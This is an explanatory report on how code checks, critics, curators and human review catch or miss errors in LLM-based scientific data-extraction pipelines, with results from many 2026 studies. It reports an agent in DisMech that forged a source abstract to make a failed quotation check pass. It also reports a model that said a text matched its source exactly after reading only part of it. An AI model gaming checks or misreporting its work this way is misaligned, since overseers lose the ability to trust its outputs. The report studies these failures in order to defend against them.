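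- Code prefers a candidate whose typical mass and interaction strength lie within known physical ranges.
- If the strength is out of range, code tests whether a factor from a fixed list of unit prefixes would bring it back.
- Code converts a value only if a reviewed list covers the quantity the model says it has read, and otherwise flags the paper for a person.
- Code rejects a curve read from a figure if it typically differs by more than a factor of 100 from at least two values in the text.

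One paper plotted the square of the interaction strength, and both the model and the code could take the square root. Sometimes both did and sometimes neither did, which put correct readings off by about eight orders of magnitude. Yuan and Ramanathan then told the model to return the plotted values unchanged and left every conversion to the code. This conversion rule reduced the error on that paper to about 10%.

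With Claude Fable 5 as the model, the automatic checks rejected or demoted candidates in 50 of 329 papers, but the pipeline recovered only 20.9% of the curves to the required accuracy. An agent that could choose its own method, write code and check its results recovered 52.6%, and Yuan and Ramanathan now keep the fixed pipeline only as a baseline. Because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't show that the checks did harm. But they didn't make up for a less flexible extraction step, even though the developers had refined the pipeline on some of the test papers.

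### Matching quotations

A quotation test checks whether the record's supporting quotation appears in the source. Exact matching can fail because of a line break or a curly quotation mark, so *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical quotations, adds two looser tests. One ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation style. The other accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the same order.

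Looser matching can let through a wrong number. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares new papers with earlier ones, accepts a quotation if its similarity score exceeds 0.6. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in the two texts. An 11-word quotation that ends in "24%" would score 20/22, or 0.91, against a source sentence that ends in "42%" but is otherwise identical, so it would be accepted.

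Exact matching rejected 15.1% of the proposed values in Wang's pipeline, over a hundred times as many as the schema and range tests did. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report lower rates for a pipeline whose agents write finance and law questions, with reference answers, from public documents. About 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that code could not find word for word in the source. Those rates include small copying errors as well as invented quotations. The pipeline rejects such an output and repeats the step.

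Code also compares the whole text with its source, while a model may stop partway. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B redo steps of one VADE task, it read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters but reported that the text matched the source exactly.

The rat record passes the quotation test, and it would also pass a stricter test that requires the value to appear in the quotation, because the sentence contains both 42 and 61. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. In the paper's pipeline, language models read records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels and fill in 76 fields, some of which control a program that decides how hard to shake the panels. One output gave 65 g as the level at which to abort a test and quoted a genuine sentence containing that figure. But the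 records set no abort level, and 65 g was the limit on how strongly the panels could respond.

A quotation test can't find omissions either, so Wu, Li and colleagues combined it with five other checks. Code tests the units and physical plausibility, compares the fields with the measurement files, and checks that the program's prediction model suits the test. A second language model extracts the same fields, and by default its results must match the first model's. The checks stopped all 17 errors, some real and some planted, in fields that the program used. Without them, 16 of those errors would have gone through. This is strong protection on one test campaign, but part of it came from the second model rather than from code.

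Even when a quotation supports the extracted value, it shows only that the record matches the source text. A language model wrote the species descriptions that Wang's pipeline reads, so an accurately quoted temperature may not be based on any observation.

### Recalculating and rerunning

Code can also recalculate a value from other numbers in the source. Absorption is the blood exposure per unit of swallowed dose, divided by the exposure per unit of injected dose. Suppose the rat paper has a table with these figures:

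| Group | Dose (mg/kg) | Exposure | Exposure per mg/kg | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | – |
| Swallowed, fasted | 10 | 2,100 | 210 | 42% |
| Swallowed, fed | 10 | 3,050 | 305 | 61% |

If the extractor records an exposure of 2,100 for the fasted rats but a percentage of 61%, code calculates 42% from the exposure and rejects the record. The arithmetic is reliable, but a model chose the inputs, so the check misses the error if the extractor has confused the two groups throughout. The extractor then supplies an exposure of 3,050, the calculation gives 61% and the record passes.

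For papers about software, a pipeline can rerun the work. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in scientific papers and runs their code where possible. A result counts as evidence only if the run used the same data, measure and model as the claim. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of 28 papers with code, but only 8 papers yielded a result that tested a claim. For 9 papers, the run failed before any experiment started, often because data or software was missing.

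The successful runs could reveal things that the paper alone didn't. One paper claimed that its system generates 3D city scenes from text instructions. When FactReview ran it with "university campus" and then "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the component that draws the scene. A single model call, given the paper and its code documentation, had marked this claim as supported.

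### Letting code apply the final rule

In FactReview, models assess the evidence for each claim, and code then marks the claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. The standard rule allows "supported" only if at least two-thirds of the applicable checks find sufficient support, no contradiction remains unresolved, and what the evidence covers matches what the claim states.

Yue and colleagues kept the claims, evidence and assessments fixed, but gave a language model the complete rules and let it assign the status. They also tested a lenient rule, applied by code, that requires only one check to find sufficient support.

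| Who assigns the status | Sound claims marked supported | Flawed or questionable claims marked supported |
|---|---|---|
| Code, standard rule | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Language model, standard rule | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Code, lenient rule | 84.7% | 10.4% |

The dataset has 4,033 sound claims and 3,050 flawed or questionable ones, so switching from code to the model adds about 130 correct approvals and 170 wrong ones. Code with the lenient rule did better than the model on both measures, so greater leniency can't fully explain the model's result. The two-thirds requirement still applied to the model's output, so the model probably made the extra errors by misapplying the other rules, such as the one on contradictions.

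This is good evidence for having models make small judgements and code combine them. Fox and colleagues also relied on a fixed rule to combine the verdicts from their fact-by-fact checks of medical notes. But code can't correct a model's wrong assessment, and 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims still passed.

### Working out the answer again

VADE combines code checks with a second attempt at each answer.

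1. A worker agent builds a reference answer from quotations and writes out every calculation. Code matches the quotations and repeats the arithmetic.
2. A second worker receives the quotations and a neutral description of each required output, but not the answer, and works out its own.
3. A third worker compares the two answers and traces each difference to a fault in the task or in the second attempt.
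4. Once the answers agree, another worker writes the question, and further agents review it.

Models do most of this work, but step 2 hides the proposed answer, as MirageCheck does.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary critic could replace the second attempt. For 133 defects that the comparison had exposed, they gave the uncorrected answers and their evidence to two inspectors in turn. The inspectors ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the construction work. They identified 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%. They often missed cases in which the answer was consistent but the evidence also supported a different one. The comparison had already found every defect in the test, so the test can't show whether inspectors would catch defects that the comparison misses.

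To test the whole pipeline, Chen and colleagues had the same model write 50 finance tasks directly from the sources in a single session. Sixteen had defective reference answers, compared with 4 of 50 tasks from VADE. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it may overstate the pipeline's benefit. VADE had discarded many weak candidates, delivering one task for every 2.9 it proposed, while the direct method had to produce a task from every set of sources. The tests for defects also resembled VADE's own reviews, which had given VADE a chance to repair the same faults. In a separate review, human experts confirmed substantive problems in 12 of 186 VADE finance tasks (6.5%).

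The whole pipeline produced the improvement from 16 to 4, and the experiment doesn't separate the code's contribution from the agents'. It also used a lot of tokens, with a median of 24.4 million per task.

### Comparing two formal versions of one statement

If a model translates a statement into formal logic twice, a program called a solver can try to prove that the two versions mean the same thing. The proof is reliable, but both versions may contain the same mistake.

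In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make shared mistakes less likely. Their models turned descriptions of small programs into logical specifications. One program was meant to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for it, eight wrongly allowed −1 when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so choosing the most common version would have selected the mistake.

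The new method has four steps:

1. The model writes specifications in ordinary logical notation, and the method keeps ten valid drafts.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express every draft, but they divide it up differently. For "p implies q", one might have a single symbol for "p implies", while the other has separate symbols for "p" and "implies".
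3. The same model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

Forcing the model to build the statement from different pieces should make it less likely to repeat an error. The table gives averages for GPT-5.4 mini and for Qwen3.6-Flash with and without reasoning, on two sets of programming tasks. The vote selects the most common meaning among the model's specifications.

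| Measure | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning, one language | 25.2% | 10.1% |
| The same, across two languages | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Accepted specifications that are correct, vote | 52% | 43% |
| The same, two languages | 60% | 57% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, vote | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| The same, two languages | 29.8% | 8.8% |

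The model's errors became less similar, though only slightly on HumanEval+. About four in ten accepted specifications still failed the scoring, which counts solver timeouts as failures. The versions in the two languages come from the same drafts, so a misunderstanding in most of the drafts can appear in both.

The method also left most tasks without an accepted specification. Voting covered more tasks partly by accepting wrong specifications, since the drafts included a correct one for only 39.2% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

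A similar check could work for the rat paper, although Dai and colleagues didn't test data extraction. One prompt would ask for the two percentages and another for the change when the rats are fed. If the extractor swaps the groups in the first answer but correctly reports a rise of 19 points in the second, code will find the contradiction. If it misreads the sentence the same way both times, the answers will agree and the check will miss the error.

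Disagreement can also expose an unclear instruction. In one programming task, the two languages mostly led to opposite answers for an empty word, a case the description didn't cover. An ambiguous field definition in a schema might cause the same kind of disagreement.

### Rules and inputs that come from models

A fixed rule can still depend on a model's judgement. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), code applies rules that no model can override, such as requiring a quoted value and a matching period for every number in a comparison. But a model acting as auditor decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. If the auditor misreads the quotations, the rules can produce a wrong verdict.

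*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) shows that a code check can depend heavily on its input, catching the most errors where the step that extracts the chemical claims was reliable. On formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the check caught only 31% of the errors, while sampling the model eight times and looking for disagreement caught 67%. However, only the code check supplied a reference value to replace the wrong one.

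Models may also write or apply the rules. An agent drafts Starling's schema, and the creep database's agent does much of its own validation, including deciding whether an equation is complete and physically relevant. Approval in the creep pipeline therefore depends partly on a model's opinion, even though the paper describes strict physical rules.

### Valid records that fail

A strict rule can reject correct records. Yuan and Ramanathan's pipeline gives low priority to curves that are nearly flat or cover a narrow range of masses, because these are often bad readings, but some real limits also have these features. A later audit of Wang's dataset found an exact match for the quotation in only 90.1% of the records that had one, although every record was supposed to have passed the same test. Formatting can explain some failures, because an extra backslash before a quotation mark makes a genuine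 quotation fail.

These losses can bias a dataset as well as shrink it. Studies sometimes report absorption slightly above 100% because of measurement error. A range test with a maximum of 100% would remove those results but keep ones that are too low by the same amount, which would bias the average downward.

A builder can reduce the losses by repeating the extraction when a check fails. When a quotation fails its check in Wu, Li and colleagues' pipeline, the same model extracts the affected fields once more, using only the part of the records those fields came from. Fields that the program needs must then pass the checks, or the run stops and a person takes over.

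## The curator and the reuse of accepted errors

Unlike a critic, which judges records one at a time, the curator decides how all the records fit together, usually after the last check, so one wrong decision can damage many correct records. Each of the curator's operations removes some errors and can create others.

| Operation | Error it can remove | Error it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | One finding counted several times | Two distinct findings stored as one |
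| Resolving conflicts | A misreading that other records contradict | A copied mistake that wins because it appears most often |
| Normalising names and units | One compound listed under three names | A value attached to the wrong compound or converted twice |
| Repairing records | A wrong or missing value | A plausible value that the source doesn't contain |
| Storing records | Repeated work on the same paper | A doubtful value that later agents treat as fact |

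### Merging duplicates

Merging software usually compares records in pairs, then joins every chain of matches into one cluster. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single bad link can merge records of different things. One record is for Sakura Sushi in Portland, another is for Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and a third contains only the name. The third record contradicts neither of the others, so the software matches it to both and treats the two restaurants as one, without ever comparing their records directly. A record that has lost its feeding state could join the results for fasted and fed rats in the same way.

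Pavani and colleagues' remedy is to verify each merge before joining two clusters. The software takes up to three typical records from each cluster, compares each record from one with each from the other, and blocks the merge if any pair conflicts or scores too low. The table gives F1 for pairs of records in the same cluster.

| Dataset | No chaining | Chaining | Verified merging |
|---|---|---|---|
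| Cora (publications) | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Geographic settlements | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| MusicBrainz (194,000 music records) | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Chaining worked well on Cora, where the pairwise matches were very precise, but failed badly on the two largest datasets. Verification prevented most of the damage, but on MusicBrainz, chaining with verification still did worse than no chaining.

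Fixed rules that forbid certain merges also help. On a restaurant dataset, forbidding a merge when two records had conflicting identifiers, such as different phone numbers, raised the purity of the clusters from 53% to 84%. A pharmacology curator could forbid merging records with different species or feeding states, but this check doesn't work when one of the records lacks the field.

Merging can also delete evidence. If two laboratories each measure 42% in fasted rats, code that removes records with identical fields will keep one record and discard the other, losing the replication. Adding the paper's identifier to the compared fields prevents this, but then an experiment reported in both a conference abstract and a journal article counts twice.

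### Copies that look like confirmation

When sources disagree, keeping the value that most of them report can preserve a copied error. If a review misprints 42% as 24% and five later papers copy the figure from the review, six sources report the wrong value and only the original reports the right one.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to check the claims against. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

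| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a strong effect on the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to them. The increases for the Gemini models were not significant, although Flash had little room to increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but with the note present it also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

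Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better than explaining them to the model. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims before the copies were removed. When it saw only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

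Copies are hard to find. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which measures how many of a report's names and numbers are new, caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, but only 17% of the cases where two outlets had each written their own version of material from one source. A paper that restates an earlier paper's value in its own words resembles this last case, so a curator may have to follow the citation to find where the value came from.

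A rule that requires two separate sources is also fragile, because every copy the detector misses counts as a separate source. With ten copies and a 92% detection rate, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, the rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims.

Unrelated papers can also seem to agree because one extractor applied the same faulty instruction to all of them. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that credits agreement only between chains of reports that share no narrator, model family or original source.

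Counting each source only once can also go too far. In Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, models estimated the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The value of three agreeing reports from one source depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Starting from even odds, and leaving out the other source, the weights that Shao and colleagues calculate imply these probabilities:

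| Correlation between the reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 65% |

An instruction to count each source once is correct only in the last row. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases with separate errors, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the errors were separate and better when the reports were copies. Three experiments by one laboratory on different animals therefore provide more evidence than one experiment, even though they share a source, and a curator should discount them less than three papers that report the same measurement.

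### Names and units

Standard names help the curator find duplicates, but normalising names can also attach a fact to the wrong term. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* is a draft paper about DisMech, a knowledge base of more than 1,600 disorders. It gives the example of an agent that labels the identifier HP:0001324 "Hypotonia", when the identifier means muscle weakness. DisMech makes agents write both the identifier and its official label, and a program rejects any mismatch. An agent that chooses the wrong term but copies both parts correctly can still pass this check.

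A fixed vocabulary can also exclude the right answer. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that records which genes small RNA molecules silence. The model has to choose gene names from a list that a text-mining service compiles for each paper. In one case the list lacked the correct gene, so the model could not report it.

Units carry the risk that two steps will both convert the same value, as sometimes happened in Yuan and Ramanathan's dark matter pipeline.

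### The AI Committee

*The AI Committee* (Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder, 2025) combines several of these operations with checking. Its system cleans tables that a language-model tool has collected from the web. Each row in these tables links to its source page.

1. An agent reads ten rows and writes a definition of each field, with examples of mistakes to avoid.
2. A relevancy agent rejects rows that are off topic.
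3. Other agents classify the page's layout and rate the site's reliability, and a fact checker compares the row with the page.
4. Code accepts the row only if the page supports it and the site's rating isn't low.
5. A remediation agent tries to correct each rejected row, and an auditor checks the correction. Another agent looks for further rows on the same page.
6. A formatter standardises the accepted rows, code removes duplicates, and a last agent discards rows that are incomplete or nonsensical.

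The test data were 303 rows on natural disasters, police misconduct and downloads of COVID-19 tracing apps. Three public health researchers prepared the correct answers.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| The same, without remediation | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, without the fact checker | 92.4% | 76.6% |
| The same, without the formatter | 92.1% | 41.1% |
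| Committee, GPT-5 | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Single agent, GPT-5 | 89.5% | 58.9% |
| Fixed rules | 92.4% | 58.2% |

When both used GPT-5, the committee scored 10.5 points higher than the single agent on precision and 7.8 points higher on recall. GPT-4o mini had the best recall, possibly because the team had refined the prompts on that model. In the published version, Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2026) report lower maximums of 97.3% for precision and 73.3% for completeness.

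The recall figures in the preprint are all consistent with an answer key of 141 rows. On that basis, remediation added 17 correct rows and about five wrong ones, so roughly three-quarters of the added rows were correct, compared with 96% of the rows the system delivered without remediation. Removing the fact checker lost only three correct rows and hardly changed precision. Removing the formatter had a much larger effect, probably because badly formatted rows failed a later check or no longer matched the answer key.

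Some repairs are hard to verify afterwards. If a page gives downloads as a percentage of a state's population, the remediation agent can search the web for the population and calculate the number of downloads. The result may be right, but it doesn't appear on the source page, so the record should keep the percentage and the population and note that the value was calculated.

Duplicates can also remain in the dataset because the code compares dates only when they have the same level of detail. For example, it would keep two records of the same flood if one were dated March 2021 and the other 14 March 2021.

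### How rejected arguments became stored results

Storing a record can drop the doubts and context attached to it, just as passing it between agents can. The critic may have approved the record by a narrow margin, but a later agent sees only a value in a table.

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) traces a clear case in a system that searches for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. Its prover agents share a library of lemmas, small results for use in later proofs. When a prover submits an attempt as complete, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it, and all three must approve. Another agent extracts lemmas from every attempt and every review.

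In three runs, 12 attempts reached the reviewers and none was approved. Ten could not have been approved because the Claude reviewer returned an error or unreadable output, which the software recorded as a failure to approve, and nothing alerted the operators. Requiring the reviewers to agree did prevent some false announcements, since Gemini approved three supposed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected.

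Every review therefore concerned a rejected attempt, yet 24 of the library's 93 new lemmas came from reviews. In one review, the reviewer corrected a prover's arithmetic, explaining that an equation gives 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this correction as a standalone result, with no sign that it came from a failed argument.

The extracting agent was strictly instructed to keep only what a text both stated and proved. This works for a proof, but a statement in a refutation may hold only if the assumption the reviewer disputes is true. Suppose a critic of the rat data writes that, if the recorded dose of 5 mg/kg were right, absorption would be 84%. A curator that collects values from critiques could store 84% as a finding.

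Later provers saw this material. Of 1,469 answers from the library, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of these 174 answers went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the prover, which had produced no reviews of its own and got the lemmas through the shared library.

These counts show only exposure, because Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the provers would have done better without the 24. Some of the lemmas were true but useless, and the other 69 also came from attempts that nobody had approved. The extracting agent was good at resisting bad proofs, taking an average of 0.25 lemmas from attempts the team had told the prover to invent, compared with 3.82 from genuine ones. The weakness was that the design treated reviews as trustworthy input.

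### Errors that produce more errors

Agents tend to imitate stored examples that resemble their current task, even when the examples are wrong. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent started with a small set of examples and followed one of four rules for adding its own completed tasks. The table gives success rates.

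| What the agent adds | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding outputs that a model had approved nearly doubled the agent's success on health-record queries, but on driving tasks it made the agent perform worse than adding nothing. A critic that lets some errors through can therefore make a shared store harmful to later agents that learn from it.

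Deleting a bad entry may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent that follows a wrong rule leaves a record of its actions, from which another agent can derive the same rule again. They found an association between earlier and later rules, which suggests this cycle but does not prove it. They propose storing only what happened, writing new guidance for each task and discarding that guidance afterwards. This approach had the highest success rate of four memory designs in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The equivalent for a dataset would be to keep the source passages and recalculate summaries from them instead of from earlier summaries.

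Biology databases had this problem long before language models. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all databases gave one group of enzymes the wrong function, and that the error then entered many research projects. Such errors are harmful because curated data is reused so widely. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.2 million manually curated statements in the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, support over a billion inferred ones, or more than 800 for each curated statement.

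### What provenance makes possible

Provenance is the stored history of a record. At a minimum, it links the record to its source passage, the model that extracted it and the critic's verdict. It should also list the inputs to any merge, conversion or repair.

With these links, a user who doubts the 42% can open the sentence it came from. If a builder discovers that one version of the extractor misread table headings, they can query for every record that version wrote. Xu and colleagues' library already stored links from lemmas to their sources, but the software never used them when adding a lemma. Xu and colleagues suggest labelling lemmas that come from reviews and marking a lemma as provisional when reviewers reject the attempt it came from.

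To handle retractions, the pipeline also needs links in the other direction, from each record to everything that depends on it. If the curator averaged 42% and 61% and a journal later retracts one of the papers, deleting that paper's record doesn't correct the average. In *StateWise* (2026), removing a wrong record from an agent's memory reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task. A pipeline should therefore try to extract a replacement after it removes a record.

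Provenance also lets a pipeline recheck old records when the rules change. In late 2021, curators of small RNA data gained a more specific term for one way of silencing genes, which left older entries true but less precise. When Green and colleagues ran their pipeline on ten papers from before the change, its answers matched the old entries for only three, but experts judged nine of its answers correct under the current rules.

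A record that matches its source can still go out of date. Wood and colleagues mention TCF25, a protein that researchers first described as a regulator of gene activity and later found to be involved in quality control of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

Agents can even forge the source. DisMech checks each quotation against a stored copy of the cited abstract. When one quotation failed this check, an agent instructed to resolve the failure wrote a false copy of the abstract with the quotation added. Every automatic check then passed. The DisMech team has since added a rule against editing these files and a test of their format, but a well-formed forgery could still pass. Denying agents write access to the stored sources and downloading some sources again for comparison would prevent or expose most such forgeries.

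### Where human curators sit

Wood and colleagues estimate that there are about 100 to 200 full-time professional biocurators worldwide. The Gene Ontology requires a trained curator to review every statement an AI system extracts from a paper before accepting it as a standard experimental one. The curator checks the experimental evidence, whether the statement is accurate and whether it follows the ontology's rules. Wood and colleagues know of no major curated database in their survey that adds AI-extracted data without human oversight.

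In Green and colleagues' pipeline, the model QwQ-32B follows the curators' own flowchart of yes-or-no questions. For each paper, the curator sees the model's reasoning, the passages it selected as evidence and its final answer. The curator then judges whether the reasoning is sound, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the chosen term and target genes are correct.

The pipeline proposed 2,538 new statements from 1,785 papers. Curators reviewed 60 of the papers and found the chosen term correct in 52 (87%), so the true share is probably between 76% and 93%. Most mistakes came from misreading the results of one common laboratory test. The unreviewed results are on a separate website, labeled as extracted by a language model.

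Review took 5 to 10 minutes per paper, compared with about 30 for curating from scratch. At that rate, reviewing all 1,785 papers would take 150 to 300 hours. Review was faster partly because curators usually didn't need to open the paper. But curators who don't open it depend on the passages the model selected, and may miss contrary evidence elsewhere in the text. Green and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained after review.

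The best evidence on human accuracy comes from curators working without language models. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) had outside scientists check 633 facts in two databases against the papers cited for them. The scientists found ten errors, or 1.6%. The paper cites an earlier study that found an error rate of 3.8% for protein interactions.

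The checkers made mistakes too. They first reported 21 errors, but about half were later excluded because the checker had overlooked the fact in the paper or because only the citation was wrong. The study didn't measure how much the curators left out. Its results also can't be fairly compared with the 13% of terms that Green and colleagues' pipeline got wrong, since the tasks differ and those terms had not yet been reviewed.

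Human curation can add a lot to automatic annotation. Caspi and colleagues estimate that curators who read the literature changed the recorded function of 13% of the proteins in an average bacterial genome. Some of these changes corrected errors, and others filled in an unknown function or made a vague one more specific. The original entries came from conventional genome software, so the figure doesn't measure how much curators would add to a language model's output.

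*Agentic Biomedical Curation* argues that reviewing every record can't keep up with agents and turns into rubber-stamping. In DisMech, people write the schema and the automatic checks, and some routine changes can enter the database without individual review. The argument is plausible, but the draft offers no measurements of rubber-stamping, and the test of which errors the checks catch is still only planned.

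## How to measure what the checks are worth

DisMech's developers still have to test which errors their automatic checks catch, and any team can run such a test on its own pipeline. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) advises builders to plant errors for the checks to find and to set any thresholds before seeing the results. The team needs a labelled sample from each stage, some planted errors, and several checks that judge the same records.

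### Sampling what each stage rejected

People have to label random samples of the papers the filter kept and the papers it rejected, the records the critic accepted and the records it rejected, and the curator's merges. For some of the papers, someone also has to extract every record from scratch, because records the extractor missed won't show up in the other samples. The labellers shouldn't see the pipeline's verdicts, which could sway them.

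The team needs to weight these samples before combining them. In the first section's example, the critic accepted 939 records, 75 of them wrong, and rejected 61, 25 of them wrong. If the team labels all 61 rejected records but only 100 accepted ones, it will find about 8 wrong records among the accepted and 25 among the rejected. Dividing 8 by 33 gives a false acceptance rate of 24%, but the true rate is 75%. The unweighted estimate is too low because each accepted record in the sample represents more than nine accepted records.

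The labels also help with later batches that nobody labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a standard formula to correct a critic's pass rate:

share correct = (pass rate + c − 1) / (a + c − 1),

where a is the share of correct records that the critic accepts and c is the share of wrong records that it rejects. In the example, a is 0.96, c is 0.25 and the pass rate is 0.939, so the formula gives 0.189 / 0.21, or 90%, which is right. But if the labelled sample had put a at 0.95, the answer would have been 94.5%. A lenient critic makes the denominator small, so small errors in a and c become large ones in the result.

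By the same paper's calculation, a better critic (a = 0.9, c = 0.7) with a 30% pass rate needs about 200 labels for an interval narrower than 10 points. The formula also requires a and c to stay the same, and a new extractor with subtler mistakes would change c.

### Planting errors

Natural errors are often too rare to measure a critic well. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds that they are unpredictable, differ between models and cost a lot to label. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 false statements by reviewers. If a critic caught 10 of those 20, its true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. At the same frequency, the experts would have to read about 5,800 reviews to find 100 errors.

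A team that plants errors knows where they are, so it doesn't have to search for them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used inserted bugs to compare CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for reviewing code, with human contractors, and the model caught many more.

An extraction team needs planted examples of all six kinds of extraction error, mixed with untouched records so that it can also measure false rejections. To plant an omission, it deletes a correct record and gives the critic the paper and the remaining records. It can test the filter by adding known relevant papers to the search results.

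The team should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. With an ordinary prompt, they caught 12.1% overall. But one of them, Pixtral-Large, caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, and neither caught any reversed trends. A team whose extractor often reverses trends could not tell from the overall rate that both models missed every error of that kind.

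### Why planted errors can mislead

Planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct long image descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro, which gave them a set of natural errors. They then planted errors in the corrected descriptions and discarded any that a language model could spot without the image. Other models still found the planted errors far more easily than the natural ones. The table shows results for GPT-5.4.

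| | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Share found, wrong numbers | 13% | 63% |
| Share found, wrong colours | 7% | 70% |
| Share found, misread text | 26% | 86% |

The gap appears within each kind of error, so a different mix of errors can't explain it. A model's leniency towards its own errors can't explain it either, since Gemini wrote the descriptions. A more likely reason is that a strong model made the natural errors while looking at the image, so they probably involve details that are hard for any model to see. The planted errors replaced details that may have been easy to see.

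Planted errors are more useful for comparing critics than for estimating how many errors will get through. The models mostly ranked in a similar order on planted and natural errors, although Claude Opus 4.6 matched GPT-5.4 on natural errors and scored only 0.09 on planted ones.

The gap is smaller in citation checking. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false references made by altering real ones and 66% of those a language model had invented.

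Planting errors can also leave clues. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences. A critic could flag these for their awkwardness without detecting the contradiction.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. If a team changes one digit in an otherwise perfect record, the critic has to notice that digit to catch the error. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models written by language models, notes that one natural output may contain several interacting errors. A critic deciding whether to reject the whole output needs to notice only one of them.

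Planted errors can look realistic without being representative. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 84% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than real ones. But more than two-thirds of the model's programs had one of just two kinds of fault, and the students' mistakes were more varied.

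A team can compare its planted errors with a small set of natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 worked multiplications in which a model had made a mistake. For each, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step and found that the model's mistake was nearly always among them. An extraction team could likewise check whether its planting method ever produces the mistakes its extractor makes, such as reading the neighbouring row.

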